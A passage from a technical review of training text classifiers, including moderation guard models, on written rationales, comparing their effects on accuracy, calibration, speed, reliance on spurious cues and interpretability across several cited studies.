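$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert,$$

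where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then labels another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.075$.

Zhu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of the model's ten votes that went to the winning answer. On 12 of the 18 tasks, training with rationales gave a lower calibration error than training on labels alone. Accuracy fell on all but seven tasks, so at least five became less accurate but better calibrated. CR was one of them, though its calibration error fell by only 0.003. On QQP, calibration error rose by 0.032.

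The largest improvements were on the four arithmetic sets and the harder science-exam set, where average calibration error fell from 0.506 to 0.059. The label-only models were very confident in many wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that label-only training can keep reducing the penalty on answers the model already gets right by making it more confident, and that a longer target text makes this harder.

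Changes in calibration and changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. Some of that correlation is arithmetic. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and its accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. A platform that wants to send doubtful posts to a moderator needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration error alone doesn't measure that.

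### Why writing first can lower the score

Because of their designs, a bad rationale written at inference can worsen LLaMA-2-7B's predictions but not DHRD's, which makes their results easier to reconcile.

Xu and colleagues also tested models that write their reasoning before answering, and these scored much lower than label-only classifiers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.65 when it wrote its reasoning first and 86.29 as a label-only classifier. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 78.14 and 86.09. Both models did worse on all seven tasks when they wrote their reasoning first, though Llama's score dropped only 2.0 points on COPA, compared with 19.7 on RTE.

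The models that write a rationale before the label could have scored lower than the label-only classifier because they write the rationale first, because they had weaker training on the label, or both. Xu and colleagues trained them without the classification loss, so the long rationales reduced the label's share of the training loss, whereas the label-only classifier trained only on the label. A cleaner test would train one model with both losses and compare the label from its classification head with the label it writes after a rationale.

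Hsieh and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in 2023. They trained the same 220-million-parameter T5 model in three ways, using the same data and rationales from the same teacher:

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale, then label | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Label and rationale as separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

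Treating the rationale as a separate task gave the best accuracy on all four datasets. Writing the rationale before the label was less than one point worse than label-only training on two of them. The gain from separate tasks was largest on ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool models. On e-SNLI, the gain was only 1.13 points with the full dataset, but training with separate tasks on one-eighth of the data could beat label-only training on all of it. These results suggest that rationales can help during training even where writing them at inference doesn't. However, the student model was small by current standards, and only e-SNLI and ANLI are classification tasks with a fixed list of labels.

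Writing a rationale can lead a model to the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 cases that the LLaMA-2-7B rationale model got wrong and the label-only model got right. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, made sense but missed the point in 18, and merely restated the question in 23. The answer contradicted the rationale in only two cases, so nearly all the errors began before the model reached its answer.

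In one of these errors, the model reasoned that a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference was about a company's decisions and chose "Business", but the dataset's label was "Science/Technology". In another, it classified the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" as asking about an entity, but the label was "Human Beings".

Both of the model's answers are defensible. The official labels follow the dataset builders' conventions, which nobody could work out from the meaning of the words. A label-only model can learn these conventions from examples, but a rationale based on ordinary meaning can lead away from them, which may explain some of the losses on topic classification. Content moderation also has conventions. If a platform counts every slur as a violation, even in quotation, a sensible rationale about the bus post will lead to a label the platform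 considers wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the losses came from the added length alone. On WiC, QQP and Winogrande, they replaced each rationale with a string of blank placeholder tokens about as long as the average rationale, and accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level. The harm on those tasks therefore came from the content of the rationales rather than their length.

### Guard models with reasoning on and off

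Writing the rationale first does not always reduce accuracy. Sreedhar and colleagues trained guard models on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and responses labelled for harm, and tested them on nine sets of prompts and responses. They also tested the models with custom policies, which are safety rules in the prompt that may contradict the ones used in training. For example, a policy for a game might allow slurs. The table gives the average F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two base models.

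| Training and mode | Llama-3.1-8B, standard tests | Llama-3.1-8B, custom policies | Gemma-3-4B, standard tests | Gemma-3-4B, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| Full rationale first | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
| One-sentence rationale first | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| Dual mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| Dual mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.830 | 0.835 |

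On the standard tests, one-sentence rationales did as well as rationales twenty times as long. On custom policies, Llama scored 0.024 higher with full rationales, but Gemma did slightly better with the short ones, so it is uncertain whether longer reasoning is needed there.

For dual-mode training, Sreedhar and colleagues randomly split the dataset so that half the examples asked for a rationale and a label, and half asked for a label alone. With reasoning turned off, the dual model scored 0.847, against 0.832 for label-only training, even though only half its training examples asked for a label alone. Turning reasoning on with the same weights made no difference on the standard tests (0.846), so this model's gain came from training with rationales rather than from writing them at inference.

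The gain from dual-mode training is also concentrated, with two of the nine tests supplying 89% of it. One is OpenAI's moderation set, where Llama's F1 on prompts rose from 0.724 to 0.796. The other is XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, where its F1 on responses rose from 0.879 to 0.925. On test items from WildGuardMix, its scores fell slightly, from 0.885 to 0.880 on prompts and from 0.771 to 0.767 on responses. So the rationales helped Llama on material from other sources but not on the kind it had trained on. Gemma also improved on OpenAI's set but got worse on XSTest.

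With custom policies, Llama still scored higher with reasoning on (0.868) than with reasoning off (0.855). The gain came from one of the two test collections, mainly from scenarios involving a game and a prosecutor. On the other collection, Llama scored slightly lower with reasoning on. A plausible explanation for the gain is that the rules stay the same throughout training on WildGuardMix, so a model that answers directly can do well without using them. Writing a rationale may make the model use the new rules. This would matter for the bus post if a platform switched to a policy that allows quoted slurs.

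The repeat experiment with Gemma is less encouraging for classifiers that don't write out their reasoning. On the standard tests, the dual model's gain over label-only training was 0.009 with reasoning off and 0.023 with reasoning on. With custom policies, the two modes differed by only 0.004. Sreedhar and colleagues say the trends are the same for both models, which is true of the general benefit of rationales but not of the comparison between modes.

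They also conclude that guard models trained with rationales need much less data. Llama scored 0.842 after training on 5,000 examples with rationales, about the same as the 0.841 it reached with the full set. Smaller samples were less reliable. Across four random samples of 500 examples, the average was 0.746, below the 0.774 the same base model scored without any safety training. Training for 50 passes over 500 examples, instead of the usual five passes, raised the score to 0.828.

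The study doesn't include a label-only model trained on 5,000 examples. Such a model might also have matched its own full-data score, in which case the rationales would not explain the savings. Hsieh and colleagues did train label-only models on each amount of data, and found an advantage for rationales at every amount. Their evidence for data efficiency is stronger, though it comes from much smaller models and from tasks other than moderation.

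The random samples also give a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. At 5,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.005. The dual model's gain of 0.015 is three times that, while the gain of 0.009 from full rationales is less than twice that. Sreedhar and colleagues trained on the full dataset once for each method, so the smaller differences in the table could easily change in another run.

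### What writing costs in speed

DHRD classified 96 to 142 times as many items per second as the same models did when they wrote a chain of thought. The ratio was highest for Llama-3.2-3B (631 items per second against 4.4) and lowest for Qwen3-8B (341 against 3.6). A label-only classifier is just as fast, because it runs the same network at inference. The speed is therefore a reason to classify without writing a chain of thought, but training on rationales doesn't contribute to it.

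Sreedhar and colleagues found a much smaller slowdown. Full rationales increased their guard model's average time per item by 170.7% (about 2.7 times as long), and one-sentence rationales increased it by 34.9%. Their label-only model also generates its labels as text, and their software processes many requests at once, which reduces the generation time per item. Xu and colleagues processed one item per device at a time by default and allowed rationales of up to 500 tokens, so their ratio is probably near the high end of what a platform would see. Sampling several rationales takes far longer. Zhu and colleagues report about 0.12 seconds per item for their label-only model and about 40 seconds for the one that wrote ten rationales.

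These figures suggest that a classifier that doesn't write rationales is the better choice for a platform that checks every post under a fixed policy. As a compromise, the platform could use a dual-mode model and turn reasoning on only for new policies or disputed posts.

### A moderation result that mixes several changes

It can be hard to credit a gain to rationales, as with RAKSHAK, the game-chat classifier of Karki and colleagues. They report macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the six categories. Their simpler system scored 0.5252, and 0.5512 after they added 16,225 comments from Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments from outside gaming. RAKSHAK used the same enlarged data and scored 0.5883, placing seventh among 35 teams in the competition.

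The last step raised the score by 3.7 points, but it combined the rationales with RAKSHAK's other additions. Karki and colleagues acknowledge that these additions may account for more of the gain than the rationales do. The rationales could even have lowered the score, with the other additions more than offsetting the loss.

The rare categories make the result more uncertain. Each category counts for one-sixth of the average, so a 0.22 rise in one category's F1 would produce the whole 3.7-point gain. Only 24 of the 42,959 original training messages were extremist. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 messages set aside for validation and testing would contain about six. A few correct predictions could move the average substantially, and Karki and colleagues don't report scores for individual categories.

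## Do the gains come from learning to reason?

A student may score higher after training on rationales because it has learned to follow the kind of reasoning they contain. For the bus post, it would have learned to identify who used the slur and whether the writer approves of it. But other explanations would also account for the higher score.

The rationale may only point to the relevant features of the text. Words like "report" and "condemns" help the student find what matters in the post, and they might help in any order. Or the extra text may act as regularisation, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting chance patterns in its training examples. In that case nearly any text would help. Finally, a model that writes before it answers gets extra computation, because it runs through its layers again for each token it writes. If that explains the gains, blank filler would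 help too.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by moving or damaging the rationales, retraining the student and checking whether the gain survives.

| Source of the gain | Rationale after the label | Words shuffled within each rationale | Rationales swapped between examples | Filler before the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | Gain shrinks, unless the student can work through the steps internally | Gain lost | Gain lost | No gain |
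| Pointers to relevant features | Gain survives | Gain mostly survives | Gain lost | No gain |
| Regularisation | Gain survives | Gain survives | Gain survives | Little gain, because filler is easy to predict |
| Extra computation | Gain lost | Gain survives | Gain survives | Gain |

### Moving and scrambling the rationale

Wadhwa and colleagues ran most of these tests in 2024. They gave the teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correct answer to each question and had it write a rationale. The student models were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA), elementary science (OpenbookQA) and how one quantity affects another (QuaRel). The table gives GPT-2's accuracy.

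| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.11 | 60.20 | 59.05 |
| Rationale before label | 67.20 | 69.71 | 66.27 |
| Rationale after label | 70.92 | 70.26 | 71.04 |
| Shuffled rationale before label | 34.56 | 41.64 | 32.88 |
| Shuffled rationale after label | 69.56 | 70.15 | 70.56 |
| 15 key tokens after label | 71.30 | 74.86 | 71.26 |
| The same 15 tokens, shuffled | 71.24 | 74.99 | 71.47 |
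| Words chosen by people, after label | – | – | 67.06 |
| Words similar to the label, after label | 63.81 | 60.02 | 59.90 |

All three students did better on all three datasets when the rationale came after the label than when it came before. A student that outputs its label first has not yet generated any other text, so extra computation at inference cannot explain the gain.

The comparison is a less clean test of reasoning than it looks, because at least some of the rationales open with the answer, as in "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds". A student that learns to write this before its label gives its answer before any reasons. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, the student whose teacher had seen the answers also tended to state the answer early in its own solutions, even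 though it had not been shown the answers itself. The rest of the text can still matter, though. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* ruled out the simplest version of this worry for its medical model, that the model picks an option first and then writes a justification that plays no part in the choice.

Shuffling the words of a rationale placed after the label lowered GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA by only 1.36 points. No student model lost more than about three points on any dataset, and all of them still scored higher than with label-only training. Wadhwa and colleagues print one example of a shuffled rationale, and it is almost the original sentence backwards, which preserves more order than a random shuffle would. But their example of shuffled key tokens is properly mixed, and those tokens worked just as well.

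When the shuffled rationale came before the label, accuracy collapsed. All three students scored below the roughly 50% that guessing would achieve on QuaRel, which offers two answers per question, so many of their outputs probably contained no usable answer. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues replaced random words with a mask marker, students trained on heavily masked rationales before the label often wrote masks until they reached the length limit. The collapse therefore reflects the difficulty of producing an answer after garbled text, as well as any loss of reasoning.

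Masking also shows that the student needs some of the rationale's words. When the rationale came after the label, the accuracy gain lasted until the team masked more than about 60% of the rationale, and then accuracy settled at the level of a student trained only on labels. Masking 60% of a rationale placed before the label pushed accuracy below that level.

To find out which words matter, the team used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output. They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens from each rationale, out of an average of 36. When the question was whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the kept tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Training on the 15 tokens worked about as well as training on the full rationale.

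Words picked by people helped less than tokens picked by integrated gradients. Wadhwa and colleagues paid crowd workers to pick up to 15 words per rationale on QuaRel. Training on these words improved Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B by about 1.5 points over label-only training, while training on the integrated-gradients tokens improved them by almost six. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly found that how well highlighted words predict the label on their own does not indicate whether they improve a classifier.

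Words that were merely similar to the answer gave almost no gain. For "bodybuilder" these might be "weightlifter" and "athlete", which relate to the answer but not to throwing a baseball. The helpful words seem to be those that connect the answer to the question.

For the filler test, GPT-2 wrote a fixed number of "unknown" tokens before its label. Accuracy rose up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell. Filler tokens never gave higher accuracy than training on rationales. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain from writing before the label, but not all of it.

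### Giving examples the wrong rationales

Xu and colleagues also call their controls "shuffled", but they mismatched rationales and examples, so that a post would come with a rationale that did not belong to it. The table gives average scores on the seven SuperGLUE tasks.

| What the reasoning head learns to predict, besides the input | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary label-only classifier, no reasoning loss) | 86.29 | 77.34 |
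| Right rationale, right written answer | 87.52 | 81.57 |
| No rationale, right written answer | 85.99 | 78.44 |
| Wrong rationale, right written answer | 82.54 | 65.06 |
| Wrong rationale, wrong written answer | 45.09 | 44.64 |

Wrong rationales left both models below their label-only baselines. If any fluent text could produce the gain through regularisation, these rationales should have helped too. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on each rationale matching its example.

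CB again accounts for most (69%) of the drop in the larger model's average, from 87.52 to 82.54. Compared with no rationales, wrong rationales lowered this model's score by 22.65 points on CB but by an average of only 0.25 points on the other six tasks.

The smaller model lost no points on CB in the same comparison, but it lost 62 on MultiRC, where it probably rejected nearly every answer. Xu and colleagues say mismatched rationales are particularly harmful on CB, RTE and COPA. Yet on RTE and COPA neither model fell more than 1.3 points below its score with the right rationales, and the smaller one scored a point higher on COPA. As with the accuracy gains, a few bad runs could have produced much of the losses.

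The collapse to about 45 is harder to interpret. In that control, Xu and colleagues mismatched the rationale and the written answer at the end of the sequence, but they do not say whether the classification head still trained on the correct labels. If it did, the collapse would be surprising, because the head has its own loss and the written answer is a small part of the other loss.

Both models seem to have given the same label to nearly every item. Each scored about 50% on WiC and exactly 65.1% on WSC, and neither correctly accepted any answer on MultiRC. The equations use the same symbol for the written answer and the head's label, so the software may have scrambled both. A classifier trained on random labels performs at about chance, with or without rationales. Until someone establishes whether the labels were scrambled, the collapse is not evidence about rationales, and the relevant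 result is the fall to 82.54.

### Why scrambled rationales help and swapped ones don't

The two sets of results look contradictory only because "shuffling" means different things in them. If the words of the bus-post rationale are shuffled, the student might have to predict "slur condemns writer nobody report attacks". The shuffled words no longer form an argument, but they still fit the post, and detecting that the writer condemns something helps the student predict the word "condemns".

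Swap the rationale with one from another post, and the student might have to predict "The writer threatens a neighbour because of her religion". Nothing in the bus post helps with that. If the swap is random,

$$P(r \mid x) = P(r),$$

so the student cannot get better at predicting the rationale by processing the post. It may even learn accidental links between the two. Pointers to relevant features would explain both results, since scrambled words still point to something in the post and swapped sentences don't.

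Wadhwa and colleagues did not swap rationales and Xu and colleagues did not scramble them, so comparing the two effects means comparing different models and tasks. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in one set-up in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic word problems, with the worked solution before the answer. Accuracy was 87.6% without solutions and 100.0% with correct ones. Swapping solutions between problems reduced it to 81.7%, while scrambling the first tenth of each solution's sentences left it at 99.9%.

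Heavier scrambling reduced accuracy more, and scrambling the whole solution reduced it to 66.6%. That is lower than with swapping, but here the model has to write the scrambled text before it answers, as in the experiments where the performance of Wadhwa and colleagues' student models collapsed.

Swapping rationales between examples does not always harm a model that writes its rationale before its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a record of a search algorithm's steps before giving a path through a maze. Models trained on correct records solved 79.9% of mazes like those in training, compared with 83.3% for models trained on records from other mazes and 10.0% for models trained on answers alone. A record from another maze contains no information about the maze being solved, so the gain over answers alone must have come from something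 else, perhaps extra computation.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, similarly paired correct answers in question answering with deliberately wrong reasoning, which misclassified the question and cited the wrong facts. Accuracy did not consistently fall. It is unclear why wrong text hurts in the arithmetic experiment but not in these two. Extra computation cannot explain DHRD's gain, however, because its classification head runs on the input alone.

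Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Regularization Through Reasoning* that the gains come from regularisation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to rate the quality of conversations, and explanations improved its results in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality measure. Some random word sequences also helped, but only if they shared vocabulary with the original explanations. If the shared words came from the explanation of the same conversation, the sequence would still point to relevant features, much like a scrambled rationale.

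Their main measure was also the penalty on unseen ratings, which can fall even if the model gets no more ratings right. The label-only models often began to overfit after one pass through the data. An overfitted model may simply become too confident in its mistakes, so some of the improvement could come from better calibration.

The best evidence that a student model learns steps comes from testing it on longer problems than those it trained on. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with 20. Models trained with correct solutions scored 83.3%, while those trained without solutions scored 18.0%, close to the roughly 15% that always answering zero would score. Scrambling 30% of the sentences in the solutions reduced the score to 43.5%, so readable steps do help on this test.

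Even then, the written steps can be wrong when the answer is right. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid solution, although every solution in its training data was valid. A two-sentence moderation rationale also has far fewer steps to learn than a 20-step calculation, so the arithmetic result may not apply to the bus post.

### Do rationales reduce reliance on spurious cues?

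If rationales point students to the right features, students should rely less on spurious cues, which are misleading features such as the slur in the bus post. In their 2022 paper *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Alexis Ross, Matthew Peters and Ana Marasović tested this on six models with 140 to 774 million parameters.

The models were trained on human-written rationales to give a label and then a rationale. Each item in the inference data is a pair of sentences. When "sleeping" or "nobody" appears in one of them, the label tends to be contradiction, and when "outdoors" appears, it tends to be implication, whatever the other sentence says. Ross and colleagues collected 333 test items on which cues like these point to the wrong label.

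With 1,000 training examples, rationales raised BART-large's accuracy on the misleading items from 73.82% to 75.86%, and its overall accuracy by 1.05 points. With 10,000 examples, rationales lowered the smaller BART-base's accuracy on the misleading items by 4.5 points. Rationales generally helped larger models in the same family more, or hurt them less. On commonsense questions, most of the gains on misleading items were no larger than the statistical error.

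It is unclear why more data would turn the benefit into a harm. Perhaps a student trained on few examples needs the rationales to find the relevant features, while one trained on many can find them from the labels alone, so the second task of learning to produce rationales only hurts its performance.

Ross and colleagues also swapped rationales between examples to test whether regularisation explained the gains. With swapped rationales, BART-large lost 0.59 points overall instead of gaining 1.05, and its gain on misleading items became a loss of 2.51 points. These figures are averages over five runs, so they are a useful check on the single runs of Xu and colleagues. However, the loss on misleading items has a standard error of 1.60, so its size is uncertain.

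The kind of rationale also mattered. On commonsense questions, rationales that explained why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points. Rationales that explained why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and they still lowered it when cut to the same maximum length. For the bus post, this would favour "the writer condemns the word" over a list of reasons the post is not an attack.

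Methods designed for the problem look more promising in later work. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), classifiers trained on given reasons with a specialised method did best on clean tests when their training data contained strong spurious cues. This held for all three datasets and at different training set sizes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) proposes having the student also correct faulty rationales, to stop it from going straight from a familiar question to a familiar answer. Both methods do more than add rationales to ordinary training, so their results do not show that ordinary rationale training solves the problem.

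### What a higher score leaves open

Suppose rationale training raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 92% on posts that contain a slur, because the classifier now allows more of the posts that quote the slur to object to it. It may have learned to recognize quotation, or only to treat the phrase "nobody should" as a sign that a post is harmless.

If swapping the rationales removes the gain and filler doesn't reproduce it, the developers can conclude that the content of the rationales changed something the classifier uses, but not that the classifier follows the argument, because scrambled words can produce nearly the same gain. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee less reliance on cues. Across the inference experiments of Ross and colleagues, changes in overall accuracy correlated at 0.76 with changes in accuracy on misleading items, but only at −0.50 with changes in the accuracy gap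 between easy and misleading items.

Altered posts would separate the two possibilities better than a larger test set. If the classifier detects quotation and disapproval, the bus post should still pass when its last sentence is changed to "I wish people would stop saying that", but fail when it is changed to "Nobody should be offended by that word". A classifier that relies on the phrase "nobody should" would fail the first version and pass the second.

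## Does rationale training make the model's internals easier to read?

Besides testing a classifier on altered posts, researchers can examine its internal states for signs that it detects quotation. Rationale training might make this easier, because a network that learns to write "the writer condemns the word" may represent disapproval in a way that a probe can detect. So far there is little evidence that rationale training has this effect. Researchers have decoded many of the expected steps from the internal states of models trained on written reasoning, but mostly without comparing them to a model trained only on labels, and some of what they decoded had little effect on the answer.

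Wadhwa and colleagues state that rationales make a model more interpretable than a black-box classifier, though its behaviour may still be hard to explain. People can read a rationale that the model displays. But their student models did best with the rationale after the label, where an operator can leave it out. If it is left out, any gain in interpretability has to come from the model's internal states.

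### How early the answer appears

A method called the logit lens applies a language model's final scoring layer to a state from an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. Earlier layers may store information in a different form, so the tuned lens first applies a correction that it learns separately for each layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,N(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big).$$

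Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the correction, $N$ is the model's usual rescaling of the state, $W$ is its scoring layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the correction so that each layer's reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. On the bus post, the lens might give "hateful" 70% at layer 10 and "not hateful" 80% at layer 30, which would suggest that something between those layers had counteracted the slur.

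Wadhwa and colleagues applied the tuned lens to three versions of GPT-2, using only questions that all three answered correctly. Judging by the layer numbers they report, they used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. When the model was trained with the rationale after the label, the correct label's probability was above 0.6 from layer 32 onward in 80% of these cases. It reached that level at layer 39 with the rationale before the label, and at layer 44 with label-only training.

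So training on rationales changed how the network arrives at its answer, even when it writes the answer first. But an answer that forms earlier is not necessarily easier to explain. A classifier that reacts only to the slur could settle on a label within a few layers, sooner than one that works out who used it. A model that ends up more confident in its answers will also tend to pass 0.6 earlier, even if its layers do the same work. The comparison also leaves out every question that any of the models got wrong, so it doesn't show where a mistaken answer comes from, which is what someone whose post was wrongly removed would want to know.

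Researchers who probe a model while it is writing can also mistake a signal of its next word for a signal of its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and had it write out its reasoning. In 353 puzzles that the model eventually solved, they examined the point just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the candidate it was about to name was right 96.6% of the time. A probe of the same design trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

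The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before. Before clearing the bus post, a guard model might write "the slur could make this post seem hateful". A probe reading the state just before "hateful" could indicate a verdict that the model never reached.

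The pattern did not hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions with a different kind of probe. In that test, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Because they had changed the model, the task and the probe, they can't say which change made the difference.

### Do highlighted words become the basis of the verdict?

The tuned lens shows an answer forming but not which words produced it. Highlighted words make this easier to test, because researchers can delete them and see how the classifier's output changes. Let $p_y(x)$ be the probability of the correct label given the full text, $p_y(r)$ the probability given only the highlighted words, and $p_y(x \setminus r)$ the probability given everything else. Two standard measures are

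$$\text{sufficiency} = p_y(x) - p_y(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p_y(x) - p_y(x \setminus r).$$

If a classifier relies on the highlighted words, sufficiency should be near zero, because those words alone support the label about as well as the whole text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the label loses support without them. When an explanation method chose the highlights, the two measures test whether its explanations are faithful to the classifier, but when people chose them, the measures test whether the classifier relies on the words people consider important.

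Suppose people highlight "Nobody should be using that word" in the bus post. A classifier gives "not hateful" a probability of 0.82 on the full post, 0.80 on the highlighted sentence alone and 0.30 on the rest. Its sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02 and its comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52, so it appears to rely on that sentence. Suppose a second classifier gives "not hateful" only 0.18 on the full post but 0.90 on the highlighted sentence. Its sufficiency is 0.18 − 0.90 = −0.72, because the rest of the post, which includes the slur, lowers the probability of the correct label.

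*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* comes closest to a before-and-after test on classifiers. Its authors trained four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six tasks, three times for each setting. One task used HateXplain, a dataset from 2021 in which several annotators labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted words in them. The label-only models trained in the usual way. For the others, the team added a second penalty,

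$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}},$$

which grows as the attention in the model's last layer departs from the highlights. At test time, the models received plain text. The highlights were therefore train-time-only rationales, like the written ones in DHRD.

Average F1 rose on six to eight of the 14 task versions, depending on the model. ModernBERT gained the most on HateXplain. Its F1 rose by 22%, from 0.499 to about 0.61, when the team counted every word that any annotator had highlighted. That was still below the 0.660 that BERT, an older model, reached with labels alone, so the highlights may mainly have helped a model that had learned the task badly. BERT gained 1% on HateXplain. Its largest gain was 14%, at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data.

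The team also compared sufficiency before and after training on the highlights, for BERT and a second model, Pythia. The scores moved further from zero, varied more, or both. They should have moved towards zero if the training had made the models rely on the highlights. Accuracy improved on some tasks, but there was no sign that people's highlights had become a better account of what the models used.

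One possible reason is that attention only loosely constrains which words the model uses. By the last layer, the state at each word already contains information from other words. A model could direct its attention to "nobody" in the bus post to satisfy the penalty and still detect the slur from the state at that position.

The measure also has weaknesses. Fragments of a post are unlike the texts the model trained on, so the model may respond to them oddly. (Masking the other words gave scores similar to deleting them.) Sufficiency also depends partly on accuracy. If training raises the probability of the correct label on the full post from 0.6 to 0.9, while the highlighted words alone still give 0.6, sufficiency goes from 0 to 0.3 even though the model uses those words no less than before.

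That dependence also partly explains why the models in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tended to be right on examples with high sufficiency scores and wrong on those with very low ones. In one task with two labels, BERT was right whenever the score was above 0.5 and wrong whenever it was below −0.5. The formula guarantees this for the model that produced the scores. For example, the difference can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text. Comprehensiveness would have been a useful second check of whether training changed what the models relied on, but the researchers leave it to future work.

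### Reading steps that a model never writes

Free-text rationales describe steps rather than pointing at words, so researchers test for them by looking for those steps inside the network. Most of this work concerns latent reasoning, in which a model does its intermediate computation in internal states instead of text. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that people can inspect such reasoning only indirectly, for example with probes.

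Coconut and CODI are methods closely related to rationale training. Both train a model on written reasoning steps, but when the model is used, it produces a few latent tokens instead of writing the steps. For each latent token, the model feeds its last layer's state back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model would feed in the word it chose. CODI first passes the state through a small extra network. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps and replaces them with latent tokens one stage at a time. CODI trains a version that writes its steps together with one that uses latent tokens, and makes their states at a key token more similar.

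In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first checked whether the models need their latent tokens. They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with both methods, using six latent tokens, then cut the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles that ask whether something belongs to a category, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of them.

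This was surprising because, on the harder puzzles, Coconut raised GPT-2's accuracy to 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a model trained on answers alone. To find the source of the gain, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, with written steps, or with latent tokens. On the logic puzzles, Coconut was as accurate when answering directly as when using latent tokens, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 points of each other. The gain probably came from the training, as it seems to in DHRD, and the latent tokens added almost nothing to accuracy.

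On arithmetic, the models trained only for latent reasoning did need some of their latent tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them. They applied the logit lens to each latent token and kept the ten highest-scoring words or numbers. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut with GPT-2, the top readings included 30, then 40, then 70.

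A search program checked every problem for such sequences. Among correct answers, it found a complete expected solution in 93% of cases for Coconut with GPT-2 and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. In this search, the program could take the numbers it multiplied or added from the question itself. When those numbers also had to appear in the latent tokens, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut with GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the others. So in most of the models, the latent tokens showed the intermediate results but not the whole calculation.

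The method itself creates some of the contrast between correct answers and other cases. The search first checks that the right answer is among the top ten readings at the point where the model answers. A correct answer always passes, so a one-step problem seems to need no evidence from the latent tokens if numbers from the question are counted. When the model answered wrongly, the program found an expected solution 24% to 36% of the time, but only about half of the wrong answers could pass the first check. The program found solutions borrowed from other problems in 2% to 8% of cases. These usually lead to a different answer, so they would also often fail that check.

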